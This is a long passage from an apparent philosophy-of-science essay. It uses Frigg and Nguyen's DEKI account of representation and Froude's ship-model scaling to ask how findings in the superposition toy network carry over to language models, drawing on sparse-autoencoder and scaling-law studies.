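Denotation is easier to establish than exemplification. *Scientific Representation Is Representation-As* (Frigg and Nguyen 2017) explains that we can sometimes make one thing denote another just by declaring that it does. We can make a swatch denote the sea this way, but we can't make it exemplify blue, because for that it has to be blue. A model can also get its denotation from words. For example, a dot on a map of New York denotes Grand Central Terminal because that name is printed next to it.

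No such label connects the toy network to one particular language model. Anyone could supply it in a sentence, but the original paper doesn't.

The toy network more plausibly denotes a type, as a model of methane denotes methane molecules in general. On Goodman and Elgin's view, a general term denotes each thing it applies to, rather than the class as a whole. So if the toy network denotes language models in general, it denotes each of them, including Claude 3 Sonnet, and a user who imputes superposition to language models imputes it to every one.

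This doesn't require each part of the toy network to denote something. Frigg and Nguyen borrow an example from the philosopher Arthur Danto, a plain red canvas titled "Kierkegaard's Mood". The canvas denotes the mood, but it is hard to see how one patch of red could denote one part of it. The toy network is between this canvas and the hydraulic machine, whose pipes denote particular flows of money. Its hidden vector may denote a layer, but its third coordinate doesn't denote any particular feature of Claude 3 Sonnet.

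It is less clear which words the toy network borrows its denotation from. Elhage and colleagues call toy models proxies for studying "the superposition we suspect might exist in real neural networks". This could mean either that the toy network denotes real networks, and Elhage and colleagues impute superposition to them, or that it denotes the superposition itself.

If real networks turned out to have no superposition, the toy network would still denote them on the first reading but would misrepresent them, like the barrel that the shipbuilder mistook for a good model of the liner. On the second reading, it would have nothing to denote, like Maxwell's model of the ether. Nguyen and Frigg count both as ways for a representation to go wrong. The first reading seems better, because Elhage and colleagues know that real networks exist but only suspect that they contain superposition.

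The choice also depends on an old dispute about names, in which Frigg and Nguyen don't take sides. Some philosophers think a name denotes whatever fits a certain description. If the description here is "networks with more sparse features than dimensions", the toy network denotes whichever networks fit it, which may not include any language models. Others think a name refers to its bearer directly, in which case the toy network could denote language models even if everyone is wrong about their features.

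Finally, the toy network may denote nothing. Under the interpretation in the first table, it would still be a language-model-representation, but it would not be a representation of any language model. This is normal for a model. Phillips built his machine largely to help economics students, and it would have portrayed an economy even if nobody had ever used it to represent a real one. Similarly, a researcher can study the regular shapes without using the toy network to denote anything. If the researcher also drops the interpretation and treats the pentagon as pure geometry, the toy network is no longer a model by Nguyen and Frigg's definition.

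### Is this better than Weisberg's categories?

We can now apply the conditions to different uses of the toy network and its variants:

| Use | What it denotes | What it exemplifies | What the user imputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving that superposition is possible | No other network | Superposition | Nothing |
| Guessing what real networks are like | Real networks, as a type | Superposition; a mixture of neurons that respond to one feature and neurons that respond to several | The same properties |
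| Studying the regular shapes | Possibly nothing | Dimensionalities that cluster at fixed fractions | Nothing so far |
| Predicting which features one layer drops (hypothetical) | That layer | Which features training drops | That the layer drops the corresponding ones |

Only the second and fourth uses could meet all four conditions. A guess is enough for imputation, because Frigg and Nguyen require only that the user end up with a testable hypothesis about the target.

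The third row helps interpret Elhage and colleagues' remark that the shapes seem "too elegant to be true", which was ambiguous in Weisberg's terms. On DEKI, the toy network can exemplify the shapes without its makers imputing them to anything. If they don't impute the shapes, finding no pentagons in a language model would not show that they had misrepresented it. They do hope that some of the geometry generalises, so somebody might impute it later.

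DEKI also handles the imagined larger network better than Weisberg's account, whose definition of an assignment seems to turn that network into a target. On DEKI, it is part of the interpretation. The input portrays the larger network, the hidden vector portrays a layer of an ordinary network, and the model as a whole can denote ordinary networks or nothing. Frigg and Nguyen say they differ from Weisberg here because the properties in their interpretation don't have to belong to a target.

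Weisberg's scheme distinguishes better between aims. It separates what happens not to exist, such as an unbuilt hotel, from what could not exist, such as a perpetual motion machine. On DEKI, a model can't denote either one. Weisberg also asks how closely the model has to match its target. DEKI has no separate condition for this, but the user can impute something as vague as they like. For example, Henighan and colleagues would need to impute only that a transition exists.

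On balance, DEKI describes the 2022 paper better than Weisberg's four kinds do, because most of the confusion about the paper is over what its parts stand for, and Weisberg's kinds classify whole uses of a model. The two schemes are compatible, though, and a researcher could use Weisberg's to describe an experiment's aim and DEKI to work out whether the experiment can achieve it.

### An account full of blanks

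A sceptic might object that DEKI explains very little. It requires a model to have an interpretation, a denotation and a key, but it doesn't specify them, and almost any choice would do. If somebody interpreted the toy network as a model of the Guatemalan economy, declared that it denotes that economy and wrote down an arbitrary key, the network would count as representing the Guatemalan economy.

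Nguyen and Frigg accept most of this. They call the key "a blank to be filled" and think that no philosophical account can fill it, because the right key depends on the science and on what the user wants to know. Naval engineers, for example, had to find out how resistance on a small hull relates to resistance on a liner. Nguyen and Frigg care that people know the blank is there and don't assume that the world is just like the model. They also regard the account's generality as a strength. An account that covers water pipes, plasticine proteins and mice can't also specify how each of them works.

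They don't need to worry much about the Guatemalan neural network either, since it would just be a very bad representation, like the barrel.

The reply is convincing for the toy network, because we learn something by trying to fill in the blanks. Trying to fill in the interpretation showed that a yes-or-no fact about a token doesn't match a number between 0 and 1, and trying to fill in the denotation showed that one sentence in the paper supports two different targets. We learn nothing new about language models from this, but we do learn what a researcher would have to decide before making a claim about them. The researcher can't use DEKI to judge whether the decision is a good one.

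The missing key is more serious because all four conditions are necessary, so a model without a key doesn't represent its target at all. The bare claim that language models use superposition seems to rely on an unstated key that carries the property over unchanged. But this key doesn't work for numbers. The pentagon has 2.5 features per dimension, and nobody would conclude that a language model has the same ratio. Elhage and colleagues list as open questions how many features we should expect superposition to hold and how to estimate the sparsity and importance of features in real networks.

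## How are findings in the toy network translated into claims about language models?

On the DEKI account, turning a finding about the toy network into a claim about language models requires a key, and Elhage and colleagues didn't write one down. The key that naval engineers wrote down for their model ships is a useful standard of comparison because it yields exact numbers and they have checked it against a real ship.

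### How a small hull predicts the resistance on a liner

In the nineteenth century, the British engineer William Froude worked out how to infer the resistance on a ship from that on a small model of it. Nguyen and Frigg explain that he divided the resistance into friction, which is the drag of the water along the hull, and wave-making resistance, which is the force it takes to push water aside into waves.

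Froude could calculate friction without a model ship. He dragged planks of different lengths and finishes, including tin foil and paraffin wax, through a tank in Torquay and derived a formula from the results:

friction = f × S × V^1.825

Here S is the area of the hull under water, V is the speed, and f is a coefficient that varies with the hull's roughness and length. For the waves he needed the model and two rules:

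speed of model / speed of ship = √(length of model / length of ship)

wave-making resistance of ship = wave-making resistance of model × (displacement of ship / displacement of model)

Displacement is the amount of water a floating hull pushes away. The speeds matter because a ship and its model make the same wave pattern only when their speeds satisfy the first rule.

Suppose the shipbuilder has a 1:100 model of a liner that must sail at 20 knots. The square root of 1/100 is 1/10, so the shipbuilder tows the model at 2 knots. If the total resistance is 1.5 newtons, and friction accounts for 1.2 of that by Froude's formula, the waves account for the other 0.3. The liner is a hundred times as long, wide and deep as the model, so it displaces 100³, or a million, times as much water.

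| Rule for the wave-making resistance | Result for the liner |
|---|---|
| Copy the model's value | 0.3 newtons |
| Multiply by the scale of 100 | 30 newtons |
| Multiply by the ratio of displacements | 300,000 newtons |

The middle row's figure of thirty newtons, roughly the weight of three litres of water, is far too low for an ocean liner's resistance. Multiplying the model's total resistance by a million would also be wrong, because friction follows a different rule. The liner has 10,000 times the model's wetted area and ten times its speed, so its friction would be about 670,000 times as large if f were the same for both hulls. But f also depends on length, so the shipbuilder has to calculate the liner's friction separately.

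No towing speed avoids this complication. According to *Scale effects and full scale ship hydrodynamics* (Terziev et al., 2022), a model with the right shape would have to match both the ship's Froude number, V/√(gL), and its Reynolds number, VL/ν, where V is speed, L is length, g is gravity and ν is the viscosity of the water. Our model matches the liner's Froude number at 2 knots. To match its Reynolds number in the same water, the model would have to move at 2,000 knots. Froude's scaling rule therefore works for only one part of the resistance, and engineers know which part.

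They also have good reasons to trust it. Froude towed models 3, 6 and 12 feet long to establish how resistance changes with size, according to the Royal Institution of Naval Architects' *William Froude the father of hydrodynamics*. He then checked his method against a full-sized naval vessel, the Greyhound. The ship's resistance under tow agreed very closely with his estimate from a small model, according to Scientific American's *Simple Explanation of Model Basin Methods*.

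### Copying the finding

Researchers could translate findings in the toy network with at least three kinds of key. Only the first has an established name.

| Key | What the user carries over | Example of a resulting claim |
|---|---|---|
| Identity key | The finding, unchanged | Features in a language model form pentagons |
| Coarse key | A direction or tendency | Sparser features are more often in superposition |
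| Scaling key | A law that relates several quantities | Part of a language model's loss is inversely proportional to its width |

An identity key, which ascribes a model's features to its target unchanged, is sometimes correct. Nguyen and Frigg give the example of a statue of Gandhi in London's Parliament Square. Viewers can ascribe the statue's humble clothes and serene face directly to Gandhi. But its plinth, which is lower than the others in the square, represents Gandhi's view of himself as a man of the people, so a viewer who also ascribed the low height to him would misunderstand the statue.

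Some facts about the toy network carry over unchanged in the same way. The limit on perpendicular directions, for example, is the same rule in 2 dimensions as in 4,000, and the mathematics is all the justification we need. (It also means that we don't need the toy network to learn this.)

If language models encode dozens of features per dimension, those features can't all form the shapes found in the toy network. For example, a layer with 1,000 dimensions that encodes 50,000 features has 50 features per dimension. A pentagon has five features in two dimensions, so dividing the layer into 500 separate planes with a pentagon in each would make room for only 2,500 features. The most crowded of the toy network's shapes, the square antiprism, has eight features in three dimensions, which would allow about 2,670.

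The amount of interference doesn't carry over either. If n directions spread out as evenly as possible in m dimensions, their average squared overlap (the square of the dot product between two unit vectors) is:

(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

When feature directions have unit length and interfere as little as possible, the average squared cosine similarity between two of them is 3/8, or 0.375, for the pentagon (five features in two dimensions). For 50,000 features in 1,000 dimensions it is about 0.001, so using the pentagon's value would overstate the interference between a typical pair of features almost 400 times.

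Justifying the identity key for pentagons would require showing that the shapes depend only on conditions that the toy network shares with language models. Nobody seems to have shown this, and the count above means the key cannot hold for every feature in a layer that encodes more than about 2.7 features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues never claimed that the shapes carry over unchanged.

A looser version of the identity key treats the toy network as an extreme case that real networks come close to. Nguyen and Frigg call this a limit key. In their example, a stunt planner wants a car to jump across a half-open Tower Bridge and calculates the jump for a perfect sphere in a vacuum. The planner concludes only that the car's path will be close to the sphere's, not that the car will meet no air resistance. The inference is sound if the path with air resistance approaches the path in a vacuum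 as the resistance shrinks to zero, and if the real resistance is small.

We can apply the same reasoning to the assumption that features are independent. For two independent features that the toy network encodes in opposite directions, the expected loss is p²/3, where p is the probability that each is active. If the features are correlated, the probability that both are active replaces p². The loss smoothly approaches p²/3 as the correlation shrinks to zero, so the argument holds for small correlations. But correlations in a language model needn't be small. In the earlier example, two features that always occur together interfered a hundred times as often as independent features would.

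Smooth behaviour isn't guaranteed either. As sparsity changes, the toy network switches abruptly between dropping a feature and encoding it, so two networks with almost the same sparsity can arrange features differently if they fall on opposite sides of a boundary. Nguyen and Frigg accept that scientists can rarely check every such limit mathematically. For mechanical models, scientists can rely on background knowledge and a long record of success, but interpretability researchers have much less of either.

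### Keeping only the tendency

With a coarse key, a user keeps only the direction of a trend in the toy network and gives up its numbers and shapes. Even then, the claim that sparser features are more often in superposition could refer to a difference between networks or between features in the same network. Elhage and colleagues mostly gave all the features in a network the same sparsity, and found more superposition in the networks they trained on sparser data. This supports the comparison between networks, but doesn't directly show whether the rarer features within a single network are more likely to be in superposition.

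Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) give some evidence for the comparison within a network in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They trained a version of the toy network in which some features occur more often than others. When superposition was strong, the most frequent features had nearly perpendicular directions, while the rarer ones overlapped more. However, their loss counted all errors equally, so a feature was more important only if it occurred more often. The rare features were therefore also the less important ones, and we can't tell whether they overlapped because they were rare or because they were less important.

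Liu and colleagues also found that superposition depends on weight decay as well as sparsity. Weight decay is a common training setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, and by changing it they could produce either weak or strong superposition on the same data. So the tendency holds only if everything else about the training stays the same. Two language models from different companies could easily violate it even if the toy network correctly represents the effect of sparsity.

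*It's Not a Game* (Nguyen, 2020) argues that toy models can be accurate even though they are very unlike their targets. Philosophers have found this puzzling, but Nguyen argues that the puzzle arises only if a model must be suitably similar to its target to be accurate. If accuracy depends instead on whether the claims we derive from the model are true, a very simple model can be as accurate as a complicated one. A toy model gives us less precise claims that apply more generally, and it can distort its target without misrepresenting it.

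Someone who concludes from Schelling's board that households in Chicago live on a grid and move for free is wrong, but someone who concludes from the same board only that fairly mild preferences about one's neighbours can produce strong segregation may well be right. Similarly, someone who uses a coarse key to translate findings from the toy network can be right about language models even if no language model contains a pentagon.

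Nguyen's argument seems correct, but it makes accuracy easy to achieve. The shipbuilder with the barrel could use a key that yields only the claim that the liner will meet some resistance. This claim is true, so the barrel would be an accurate model, but it would be useless for choosing an engine. Nguyen requires users to interpret a toy model appropriately, and this requirement has to exclude keys that make a model accurate by yielding claims with almost no content.

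So is the coarse claim about sparsity specific enough to be false? Suppose a researcher had a reliable list of a language model's features and compared the rarest thousand with the most common thousand:

| Rare features in superposition | Common features in superposition | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | True |
| 40% | 90% | False |
| 51% | 50% | Unclear |
| 100% | 100% | False as stated, but perhaps beside the point |

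The claim has content because it could be false. In the third row, a user would still need to decide how large a difference counts. The result in the fourth row could easily occur, because Liu and colleagues conclude that all the tokens in the language models they studied are in superposition. "More often" would then be the wrong comparison, and the user would have to measure how much each feature overlaps with the others. Rare features might overlap more with their neighbours even if every feature overlaps with something.

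Slightly vaguer claims fail the test. "Sparsity affects superposition" would be true in both of the first two rows. "Language models can have superposition" would still be true no matter how many language models were found without it.

A coarse claim is useful for some purposes and not for others. Nguyen and Frigg allow a key to yield a range, such as a ship's resistance at 10 knots being between 90,000 and 120,000 newtons, and a shipbuilder can still use that range to choose an engine. Similarly, a researcher deciding where to look for interference could start with the rare features. But a researcher who wants to list every feature in a language model needs at least a rough number, which a tendency can't provide.

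The coarse key is only partly justified. Full justification would require evidence that the tendency persists despite the differences between language models and the toy network, such as correlated features, smoother activation functions and many layers. The outside replications used toy networks, and even there the boundaries shifted with the activation function. More experiments on toy networks can make the tendency more credible, but someone also has to measure it in a language model, just as Froude had to test his method on a full-size ship, the Greyhound, as well as on models.

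### Carrying over a law

Liu and colleagues give the most developed account of how the toy network corresponds to language models. They set out to explain neural scaling laws, the regular patterns by which a language model's loss falls as the model, its training data or its computing budget grows. They asked how the loss depends on a network's width m, the number of dimensions in its hidden vector.

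They kept the ReLU output model and changed the data. Each feature i is active with probability pᵢ, and an active feature's value is a random number between 0 and 2. On average, one feature is active per input. Their largest experiments used 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024.

Weight decay controlled the amount of superposition in the network. A positive setting shrinks all the directions, so the network drops the features that aren't worth keeping. A negative setting, defined for these experiments, pushes every direction towards length 1, so the network encodes every feature. Superposition was measured by counting the features whose directions were longer than 1/2. This number was close to m under weak superposition and close to the total number of features under strong superposition.

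Under weak superposition, the loss comes mostly from the dropped features. An active feature takes a random value between 0 and 2, and the square of that value averages 4/3, so the loss is about 4/3 times the sum of the dropped features' probabilities. How fast the loss falls as the network widens depends on the data. If the probability of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α greater than 1, the loss is ideally proportional to 1/m^(α − 1), where m is the network's width. For α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only about 13%.

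Under strong superposition, the network drops no features, and the loss comes from interference between them. The squared error grows with the squared overlap between feature directions, which is close to 1/m for evenly spread directions when features far outnumber the m dimensions. Doubling the width should therefore halve the loss, almost regardless of how often the different features occur. Liu and colleagues trained networks with three very different patterns of feature frequencies and fitted the loss to a power of 1/m, and all three exponents were close to 1.

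The exception to this rule is when a few features are much more common than the rest (α above about 1.5), which raises the exponent to roughly 2(α − 1). Liu and colleagues found this by fitting their results, and say they can't predict exactly where the change occurs.

To apply the law to language models, they matched the following quantities:

| Toy network | Language model |
|---|---|
| Features | The tokens in the vocabulary |
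| Width m | The width of the hidden vector |
| The matrix W | The language-model head, which turns the last hidden vector into a score for each possible next token |
| Probability that a feature is active | Frequency of the token in text |
| Squared error | The part of the prediction loss that depends on width |

The last match needed an argument, because language models train on cross-entropy, which penalises them for giving the correct next token a low probability. Liu and colleagues show that if the overlaps are small, the part of the cross-entropy that depends on width also grows with the squared overlaps. They assume here that the hidden vector already points in the direction of the correct token, so they leave out any mistakes the model makes in working out which token that is.

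They then examined four families of open models: OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, from about 100 million to about 70 billion parameters. Every token had a direction of non-zero length, and there were far more tokens than dimensions, so they classified all the models as having strong superposition. Token frequencies followed a power law with α close to 1, comfortably within the range where the law should hold. They measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted:

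loss = C / m^k + constant

C and the exponent k are the same for all the models, but the constant term depends on the model family and the text. This term is included partly because language is unpredictable, so even an infinitely wide model would make errors. For the Chinchilla models, the exponent was inferred from published results on how loss falls with the number of parameters.

| Networks | Fitted exponent |
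|---|---|
| Toy, frequencies fall exponentially | 1.01 ± 0.05 |
| Toy, frequencies fall as a power law | 1.0 ± 0.1 |
| Toy, frequencies fall linearly | 0.89 ± 0.05 |
| OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia | 0.91 ± 0.04 |
| Chinchilla (inferred) | 0.88 ± 0.06 |

The language models' exponents are close to 1, although 1 is slightly outside both ranges. If a language model becomes ten times as wide, the width-dependent part of its loss falls to a tenth with an exponent of 1, and to about an eighth with an exponent of 0.91. This is a good result for a toy model that had no transformer layers and was not trained on text.

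### How much the fit justifies

The scaling key resembles Froude's. Liu and colleagues carry over a relation between quantities instead of copying the toy network's loss, just as Froude didn't copy the model's resistance. They also give a reason to expect the relation to hold at any size, and they set aside a part of the loss that the toy network doesn't cover. But Froude calculated friction from separate experiments with planks, while Liu and colleagues had to estimate sixteen constants, one for each combination of model family and text, from the same losses that they used to estimate the exponent. Their key also predicts only how a language model's loss changes with width, not how large the loss will be.

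Treating tokens as features has the great advantage of making the features countable, but it also makes strong superposition almost unavoidable. A language model with 50,000 tokens and a few thousand dimensions has to give its tokens overlapping directions to predict them all. We learn little from this overlap about features such as references to Martin Luther King, the kind that Elhage and colleagues wanted to find.

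If the relevant features were concepts rather than tokens, and their frequencies fell with α close to 2, weak superposition would produce an exponent of about α − 1, which is also close to 1. Liu and colleagues can rule out this explanation of the exponent for tokens because they measured the tokens' frequencies, but nobody has a comparable list of concepts.

As a second piece of evidence, Liu and colleagues report that the average squared overlap between tokens in the language-model head is roughly 1/m, though the data were too noisy for them to fit a line. Randomly chosen directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the measurement can't show that training arranges a language model's tokens the way it arranges the toy network's features. Still, if almost any arrangement that fills the space gives the same law, the law is more likely to carry over to networks that differ from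 the toy network in other respects. In that case, the justification comes mostly from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, and less from the toy network than one might think.

The most serious gap is that wider language models usually also have more layers, so a fall in loss could be due to either width or depth. Liu and colleagues suggest that the loss is the sum of one part that depends on width and another that depends on depth, and that the two should be similar in size in well-proportioned models. If so, the measured exponent would still be close to 1. But they don't know how the depth part behaves, and they expect it to matter more in models above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly added layers.

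Among toy networks of the same width, those with stronger superposition had a lower loss, so Liu and colleagues propose that encouraging superposition could let smaller language models match larger ones. As support they mention nGPT, an architecture that forces certain vectors to have length 1 and trains faster than usual. This proposal switches to a looser correspondence between the toy network and language models. The fitted exponents don't justify it, because they describe how loss changes with width in models that already have strong superposition, and nGPT could train faster for other reasons.

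Members of the same group have kept working on these questions. *Emergent phases of superposition* cites two of their papers from 2026, one on how loss scales with depth and one on the coefficients in scaling laws. These papers can extend the translation from the toy network to language models, but they aren't an independent check on it. A more direct check would be to train language models that differ only in width and see whether doubling the width halves the part of the loss that depends on it. Researchers could do this without knowing a language model's true features, which they would need to know to test a claim about pentagons or sparsity.

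## Why does an unclear target make those claims hard to test?

A claim of accuracy needs a target, and the same result can refute the claim under one target but not another. Suppose a researcher finds that the dimensionalities of a language model's features don't cluster at any particular fractions. A claim that they cluster in this language model would be false. A claim about most networks with sparse features could still be true, since this is only one exception. The result would be irrelevant to a claim about only the toy network.

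Transfer claims are claims about language models that rest on a finding in the toy network. They are hard to test if nobody has named the target, because a defender of the claim can choose one after seeing the result. The defender needn't be dishonest, since two people may have understood the claim differently from the start.

### One finding and four targets

The finding that dimensionalities cluster at fixed fractions (3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8) is precise, but the test it needs still varies with the target:

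| Target | Test required | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| One named language model | List all the features that one layer encodes and measure their directions | Nobody has such a list |
| A class of networks | Draw a boundary around the class and measure a fair sample of its members | Some small ReLU networks have the clusters; nobody knows how many other networks do |
| An imagined network | Derive the result, since there is nothing to measure | Perfectly even directions all have the same dimensionality |
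| The toy network itself | Train it and calculate the dimensionalities | The claim is true, and two outside groups have reproduced it |

Measuring a feature's dimensionality in a named language model requires a complete list of the model's features, because the formula adds up the feature's overlaps with all the others. If five features form a pentagon, for example, each has a dimensionality of 0.4. If a researcher has found only four of them, the formula gives about 0.42 for the missing feature's two neighbours and about 0.54 for the other two. The single cluster then looks like two, one of them close to the value of 0.5 for an antipodal pair.

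There may not even be one correct list. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) rejects the assumption that a network has one true decomposition into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the real one, and Williams and colleagues would judge decompositions of a network by how well they help researchers predict and change its behaviour. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) instead argues that a network contains a unique idealised explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can try to match. If Williams and colleagues are right, dimensionalities might cluster in one decomposition of a language model but not in another, so anyone who claims that they cluster has to name the decomposition.

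Testing a claim about a class of networks requires a sample from the class as well as a definition of what belongs to it. If a researcher drew 20 networks at random from the class and none had the clusters, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of the class have them. But researchers usually study whichever open models are convenient, and the calculation doesn't apply because those models aren't a random sample.

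Even among small ReLU networks, the regular shapes may be less common than the original results suggest. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained networks on equally important features and varied how often each was active. When each was active on a quarter of inputs, the directions had the angles of a pentagon. When each was active on one input in a thousand, there was no clean geometry, only an upper limit on the interference between any two features. Many of a language model's features are probably at least that rare. (Olah and colleagues looked at the overlaps between pairs of features and didn't report dimensionalities, so this is only indirect evidence about the clusters.)

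The imagined network free of interference is of no use here, because each of its features has its own neuron and so has a dimensionality of 1 by definition. We could instead imagine a network that compresses its features perfectly evenly. Mathematicians call n directions of length 1 in m dimensions a tight frame if

Σⱼ WⱼWⱼᵀ = (n/m) × identity matrix

The squared overlaps of any one feature with all the features, including itself, then add up to n/m, so that feature's dimensionality is m/n. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) uses this proof to derive the toy network's fractions, such as 2/5 for five features in two dimensions and 3/4 for four features in three. It also points out that different shapes can have the same fraction. A cube and a square antiprism both have eight corners in three dimensions, so both give 3/8, and we can't tell from the fraction alone which one a network has formed.

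The proof complicates tests on large networks, because a large number of random directions is already close to a tight frame. With 50,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, nearly all dimensionalities fall between 0.0192 and 0.0200. A researcher who found this narrow cluster in a language model might think it confirmed the prediction from the toy network, even though the cluster can appear without training having arranged the directions. A fair test would have to look for several separate clusters, as in the toy network, and compare the result with random directions.

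### Limits set before and after a result

Claims can legitimately have a narrow scope. Elhage and colleagues called the geometry "much more uncertain" than superposition itself in the original paper, before anyone had looked for it in a language model. If somebody now showed that language models have no pentagons, Elhage and colleagues could reply, without inventing an excuse after the fact, that they never claimed there would be any.

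"Toy Models of Superposition" sets this limit only in part, because it doesn't specify which networks should have the shapes. A comment by two of its authors, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, helps a little. They found that cleaner structure often emerged when more features had to share the same space, especially at high sparsity, and when training took longer. A researcher could use these conditions to choose where to look for the shapes. Four months later, Henighan and colleagues added that the original study covered only unlimited data, though no failed prediction had forced them to add this limit.

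A researcher retreats by narrowing a claim after it fails a test. For example, a researcher might claim that language models arrange their features in regular shapes, find no such shapes, and then say the claim was only ever about networks with independent features. The narrower claim may well be true, and finding out where a result stops holding is a normal part of science, but the narrower claim has not yet passed a test of its own. The researcher could test it by predicting that the shapes will appear in a network trained on text from which the correlations have been removed, and then checking.

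To tell the two cases apart, we need to know what the researcher claimed before the measurement, which is hard to work out from a vague sentence about "neural networks".

### Clumps in a one-layer transformer

Anthropic published the first detailed comparison with a language model a year after the toy network. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer whose MLP had 512 neurons. They recorded the neurons' activity on 8 billion tokens and trained sparse autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features to break it down. Most of their analysis concerns a run with 4,096 features, of which 168 were never active in 100 million examples.

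The features were much easier to interpret than the neurons. One of the researchers scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant he could not guess what the feature or neuron stood for, while anything that scored above 8 seemed quite interpretable to the group. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. No neuron responded similarly. When the group replaced the neurons' activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, the transformer kept 79% of the MLP layer's improvement to its predictions.

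As a control, they also shuffled the numbers within each of the transformer's weight matrices and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model. Many of its features responded to a single token, but they could not make much sense of the rest. So the interpretable features don't come from the text alone.

The toy network had led Bricken and colleagues to expect roughly evenly spaced feature directions, because the directions of equal and independent features push one another apart in that network. In the transformer, related features instead formed dense groups. For example, the smallest autoencoder found one feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits, while the autoencoder with 4,096 features found three, with similar directions. The researchers concluded that their earlier picture "was missing something crucial".

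"Towards Monosemanticity" suggests that features have similar directions mainly because they have similar effects. One of its base64 features is active mostly on letters and another mostly on digits, but both make mostly the same next tokens more likely. Features in the basic toy network don't share effects in this way, because each has a separate output to reproduce.

The clumps count against the claim that features in language models are evenly spaced, but not against the demonstration that superposition is possible. Bricken and colleagues treated the clumps as something their theory had to explain, as people do when they take language models to be the target. They did not defend the toy network by saying that it had never been about language models.

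However, they also became more confident that "some version of the superposition hypothesis" is true. They had other grounds for this, including the number of interpretable features and those features' sensible effects on predictions. But a hypothesis that allows both evenly spaced and clumped features is harder to refute than the one the toy network suggested. They also consider that some features might be continuous families rather than single directions, in which case there may be no correct number of features to find.

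Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, confirmed part of the result. He trained an autoencoder on another one-layer model and found that a significant fraction of the autoencoder's features were interpretable. But more than half of the features were very rarely active, and nearly all of these detected the same direction. He could not work out what that direction meant.

### What a sparse autoencoder can test

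A sparse autoencoder approximates the activity of a layer, x, as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how active the feature is. During training, a penalty on the fᵢ keeps most of them at zero. The researcher chooses the number of features. The method assumes that features are directions, that they add up, and that few are active at once, so it can't provide independent evidence for any of these assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly say that the sparse autoencoder approach specifically interprets features as linearly accessible, an interpretation they don't commit to themselves.

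A list of more features than neurons is weak evidence of superposition. *Case Study*, an online assessment of the hypothesis, gives two other explanations for such a list: the network may encode things redundantly, or the autoencoder may have more entries than it needs.

The autoencoder's size also affects the dimensionalities. If n directions of length 1 share m dimensions, their average dimensionality can't exceed m/n. For the 512 neurons in Bricken and colleagues' transformer, this limit is 0.125 with 4,096 features and about 0.004 with 131,072. The lowest fraction listed for the toy network is 0.375, and at most a third of the 4,096 features could reach it. So a researcher could almost rule out the toy network's clusters by choosing a large autoencoder, without learning anything about the transformer.

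Even the clumps might come partly from the method. In one large autoencoder, more than a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as physics or mathematics. The network might instead encode "the" and the context as two separate features. The penalty on activity makes the autoencoder less likely to find those two, because it would have to activate both instead of a single combined feature. The hundred combined features would have similar directions because they all contain the direction for "the". Bricken and colleagues say their penalty may favor sparsity too much, but they believe the transformer does encode some of these combinations, because doing so lets it make sharper predictions.

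Other results are better evidence because the autoencoder was not trained to produce them, so they could have turned out differently. For example, its training did not use the transformer's predictions, but when Bricken and colleagues artificially activated a feature, the transformer's output changed in the way their interpretation suggested. They also trained a second transformer from a different random starting point and looked for matching features. The median correlation between the activity of a feature and its best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

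The way researchers develop these methods may be somewhat circular. Bricken and colleagues say that toy models with known features were crucial to their early progress, because they could check whether an autoencoder had found those features. This is sensible, but if we trust an autoencoder because it recovers the features of toy networks, we are assuming that a language model's features are similar enough for the method to work there too. We can't then use its output as fully independent evidence that they are similar.

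### A toy network built to match one transformer

Olah and colleagues returned to the toy network in 2025 with a much more definite target. They wanted to explain certain patterns in Bricken and colleagues' transformer. They attribute these patterns to interference weights, which are connections between features that exist only because the features share space.

In the pentagon, the matrix WᵀW connects each of the five inputs to each of the five outputs. The network is supposed to copy its input, so ideally each input would affect only its own output. But 20 of the 25 connections link different features, and when only one feature is active, the network would do better without that feature's connections to its neighbours. Olah and colleagues consider two ways to define these unwanted weights. One compares each weight with its ideal value, and the other measures how removing the weight changes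 the loss.

Their toy network had 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2% of the time. They compared it with the transformer in two ways:

- Most weights in the toy network form a large heap around zero, with a small separate group of high values. In the transformer, a feature for Hebrew text shows much the same pattern. It has little effect on most tokens and strongly promotes a small group of Hebrew characters.
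- Two toy networks trained from different seeds agree on the useful weights but not on the interference weights. In the two transformers, the matching features for Arabic script have activity that correlates at 0.91, but their effects on tokens correlate at only 0.23, because they agree on the Arabic characters and differ on almost everything else.

We know the toy network's features, so we can be sure that the heap around zero is mostly interference. Olah and colleagues infer that interference probably causes the heap in the transformer too.

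The clear target makes it easy to see which observations matter, but the match still isn't a strong test, because Olah and colleagues chose the toy network's settings to produce it. For instance, they stopped training early because this reproduced the transformer's patterns better. The first toy network also failed to match the base64 feature, whose useful weights and interference weights overlap, so they built a more complicated one with 128 features in 16 dimensions, in which each output depends on several inputs. This network shows the overlap, but they couldn't find a version that kept all the patterns they wanted when training ran to completion.

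Building a toy network is a reasonable way to find a possible explanation, and the note claims little more. It describes itself as very preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in it. The explanation would have stronger support if the toy network correctly predicted a fact about a transformer that nobody had used to design the network.

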